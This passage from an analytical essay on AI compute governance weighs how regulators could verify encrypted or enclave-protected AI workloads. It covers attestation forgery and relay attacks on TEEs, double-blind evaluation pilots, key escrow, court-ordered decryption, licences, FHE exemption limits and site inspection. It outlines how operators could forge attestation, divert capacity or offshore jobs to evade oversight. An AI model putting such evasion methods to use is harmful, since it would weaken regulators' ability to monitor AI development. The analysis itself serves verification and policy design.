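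This is worse for an overseer than a data leak, because an operator could show a valid report for the approved program while running a different one.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a smaller device from $159 worth of parts. It makes the memory discard new data, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. On Intel machines, they used the device to forge the attestation of a virtual machine they controlled. Installing it requires physical access only once, for a few minutes.

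When Chuang's team disclosed their attack, Intel replied in the notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type remain out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). This position is defensible when the customer is, say, a hospital that trusts the cloud company to guard its building, but it does not help an overseer who suspects the building's owner.

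Some attacks need only software. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD processors that lets the cloud company's management software read and change a protected job's memory or forge its attestation. *SKYFALL*, a side-channel attack, recovers data that a protected job has left in an AMD processor's cache. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with updates. Attestation reports include version numbers, so an overseer can reject machines that lack the updates.

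Attestation does not show where a machine is, either. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker can let a user verify a genuine machine and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a chip is in a known data centre, or plan to accept only listed chips. A regulator could keep a similar list and send inspectors to look for added devices.

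### Why rival states may not trust the chip maker

Gloria Z points out that anyone who can use a manufacturer's certification keys could produce valid attestation reports without the chip. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American, so a Chinese inspector who relied on their reports would have to believe that the US government had no access to those keys. An American inspector would have similar doubts about Chinese chips. Cankaya's treaty design therefore treats every processor as untrusted unless the state relying on it made the chip at home.

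Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers today's TEEs probably good enough for checking commercial models, but not for protecting state secrets, because their designers did not have attacks by great powers in mind. Harack's possible solution is a secure data centre that two states oversee together. Each state would run its jobs at home, where the hardware would record hashes of the data, and later bring the original data to the shared centre for checking. FHE ciphertexts would match their hashes too, so a treaty would also have to require the key or the plaintext.

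Attestation also covers only the protected job, and the operator could run a second job alongside it. Gloria Z calculates the possible effect in a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. An operator who diverted 1% of that capacity would reach 10²⁴ operations, a limit in one proposed treaty, in less than four months.

### The OpenMined pilot

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tested a TEE with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI, now the AI Security Institute). They wanted to find out whether an evaluator could test a company's model without seeing the model or showing the company its questions. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic supplied a model, and AISI a set of biology questions, to a protected H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

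Each side first published a mock version of its material so that a researcher could write the test program without seeing the originals. Both organisations read and approved the program, and the TEE then received the model and the questions over encrypted connections. Neither side saw the other's material, but the researcher could see the model's architecture. Only the researcher who had started the test received the results. Nvidia and Microsoft ran the services that checked the attestation.

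The process took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call, and all but 71 seconds were spent agreeing on and approving the test.

Nothing in the pilot was secret, since the model was GPT-2 and the questions were five rows of a public dataset. Harack writes that the organisations ran code on private data and that the approach could work at scale today, but the pilot is weak evidence for this. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot missed the central goal of protecting two organisations' real assets.

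A second pilot came closer. In August 2026 Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had let two outside evaluators test a Gemini model: Singapore's AI Safety Institute and AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing. Google could not see the test prompts, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. But Trask and colleagues admit that the evaluators could not inspect all of Google's code, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, so the evaluators still had to trust the company they were testing.

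In both pilots, the TEE ran only tests that everyone involved had agreed to. The pilots therefore provide no evidence about whether attestation could account for everything a data centre does.

### Depositing keys with the authorities

If a customer insists on FHE, a law could require it to deposit a copy of its secret key with an authority (key escrow). The cloud operator would accept only ciphertexts made with registered keys. The authority could test a deposited key by encrypting a random number with the customer's public key and checking that the deposited key decrypts it. Storage would be easy, since a CKKS key with 65,536 coefficients of −1, 0 or 1 takes about 16 kilobytes.

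The US government tried escrow in 1993 with the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Two agencies each held half of every key. A year later the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass the escrow, and few people adopted the chip.

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) make the best-known case against key escrow in *Keys Under Doormats*. Rivest, who proposed computing on encrypted data in 1978, was one of the fifteen authors. They make three main objections. Secure messaging systems now delete keys after use so that someone who steals a key cannot read old messages, and escrow would mean keeping those keys. Giving the authorities access also makes software more complex, which creates new flaws. A store of keys attracts attackers, because one break-in exposes many people at once. They also ask which governments would get access when a product is sold worldwide. As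 an example of the danger, they cite intruders who used a Greek phone company's built-in wiretapping functions to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported a similar breach, in which hackers linked to China copied information on court-ordered wiretaps from American phone companies.

Levy and Robinson (2018), two officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, replied in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* that critics should judge specific designs. They accepted that governments can't expect access every time, and that no design should give governments unrestricted access to users' data.

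Unlike escrow for messages, which would involve billions of phone users, escrow for encrypted AI jobs would involve companies renting expensive hardware. FHE customers also tend to keep their keys for a long time already, because each new key for a system like Bel-0 requires a new set of very large evaluation keys. With escrow, they would therefore lose little of the protection that comes from deleting keys. Theft of an escrowed key could still expose everything a hospital had encrypted under it.

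Splitting the key reduces this risk. Suppose five authorities hold shares and any three can decrypt. If a thief has a 5% chance of breaking into each one, and the break-ins are independent, the chance of getting at least three shares is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ = 0.12%

A flaw in software that all five used would make the chance much higher. With threshold decryption, the authorities could also decrypt one prompt without assembling the whole key, so a court could limit its order to a single job. This answers part of the objection about concentrated targets, but it makes the software more complex, and customers still have to trust that three authorities will not collude.

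### Ordering the customer to decrypt

A court could instead order the customer to hand over the key or the plaintext once it has reason for suspicion. The United Kingdom's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 allows such orders. Refusal can lead to two years in prison, or five in cases involving national security or child indecency.

This avoids a central store of keys and requires nothing of legitimate users until an order arrives. The operator would have to keep the ciphertexts so that the court could check the customer's answer against them. For Bel-0, the ciphertexts from a million requests with 100-token answers would take up about 1.4 terabytes. The court should ask for the text of the prompts where possible, because exact CKKS results can reveal the key.

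Compelled disclosure only works after someone has become suspicious, and encryption hides many of the signs that would raise suspicion. Disclosure orders also fail if the customer has deleted the key or is in a country that ignores them. Someone planning a serious attack may prefer two years in prison for withholding the key to a longer sentence for what the prompts contain.

### Declarations, licences and free limits

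A law or treaty could list the data centres it covers and let them run only declared jobs. For each job, the customer would declare the program and model, how it protects the data, who holds the key, and what the job is for. Gloria Z notes that an overseer then has to check that the declarations are accurate, that the jobs follow the rules, and that every job has been declared.

The operator could check the program of most FHE jobs by reading it, but would have to rely on the customer's declaration of its purpose. A false declaration could be an offence in itself, which would be easier to prove than misuse. Legitimate users would have to complete paperwork and tell the operator about confidential projects.

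If nobody can explain a job to the overseer, for example because the customer has encrypted the program too, the operator could refuse to run it or require a licence. A hospital might get a licence after identifying itself and agreeing to decrypt on request. This rule would stop unexplained jobs at covered sites, but it would also delay lawful research, and the process would be harder for small companies than for large ones. If the authority gave out licences easily, dishonest applicants would get them as well.

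A free limit could spare most users the trouble. Suppose a regulator exempted FHE jobs on up to 1,000 B200s for 30 days. At Bel-0's efficiency, such a job performs

1,000 × 3.4 × 10⁹ × 2.6 × 10⁶ seconds = 8.8 × 10¹⁸

useful operations, about 36,000 times fewer than the training of GPT-3 took. The limit would therefore be safe for a rule about frontier training, though the regulator would have to lower it as FHE becomes faster. It must not apply to TEEs, because the same chips could do more than 2 × 10²⁴ operations of protected training in that time. The operator would first have to confirm that a job really used FHE. The exemption would do nothing against misuse of a finished model, since planning an attack may take only a few prompts.

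### Inspecting the site

On-site inspectors could count chips, compare the wiring with the plans, and look for devices attached to the memory. Cankaya's design also includes continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre and which machines they touch, along with sensors for suspicious radio or sound signals. Cankaya expects states and companies to accept such a system only if it costs less than 10% of what the monitored hardware costs, and preferably less than 1%.

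On-site inspection would make attestation more reliable, because the cheapest attacks on TEEs need physical access. It would also help find undeclared jobs. But inspectors cannot read data that a machine processes under FHE, and they cannot find chips in a building that nobody has declared.

### Options for the eight accelerators

The table applies the rules to the company that summarises its documents on eight rented B200s.

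| Rule | What the regulator can learn | Cost to the company | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE with an approved classifier | Which program runs, and warnings about prompts | 1–3% of performance if well configured | Physical tampering or forged attestation |
| Key split among authorities | Any prompt, if enough authorities agree | Risk of theft or abuse | An operator accepts unregistered keys |
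| Court order to decrypt | Prompts named in the order | None until an order arrives | The company has deleted the key |
| Declaration or licence | Program, key holder and stated purpose | Paperwork and delay | The company lies about the purpose |
| Free limit for FHE | Customer and size of the job | None | Eight chips are always exempt |
| On-site inspection | Number of chips, wiring and added devices | Probably a slightly higher rent | The prompts stay unreadable |

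To restore inspection, a trusted execution environment (TEE) running an approved classifier gives the regulator the most information with little overhead, as long as the regulator does not suspect the cloud operator. If the operator and the company belong to the same state and the overseer is a rival state, the overseer would also need its own guards, inspections and chips.

Most of these rules stop working if the company sends the job to a country that has not adopted them. FHE makes this easier, because the company doesn't have to trust the foreign operator with its documents. A court order would still work wherever the machines are, because it binds the company that holds the key. A duty to deposit keys could also bind the company, but the foreign operator would not be required to report an unregistered key. If the company ran the model on its own chips in its office, the regulator might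 never learn that the job existed.
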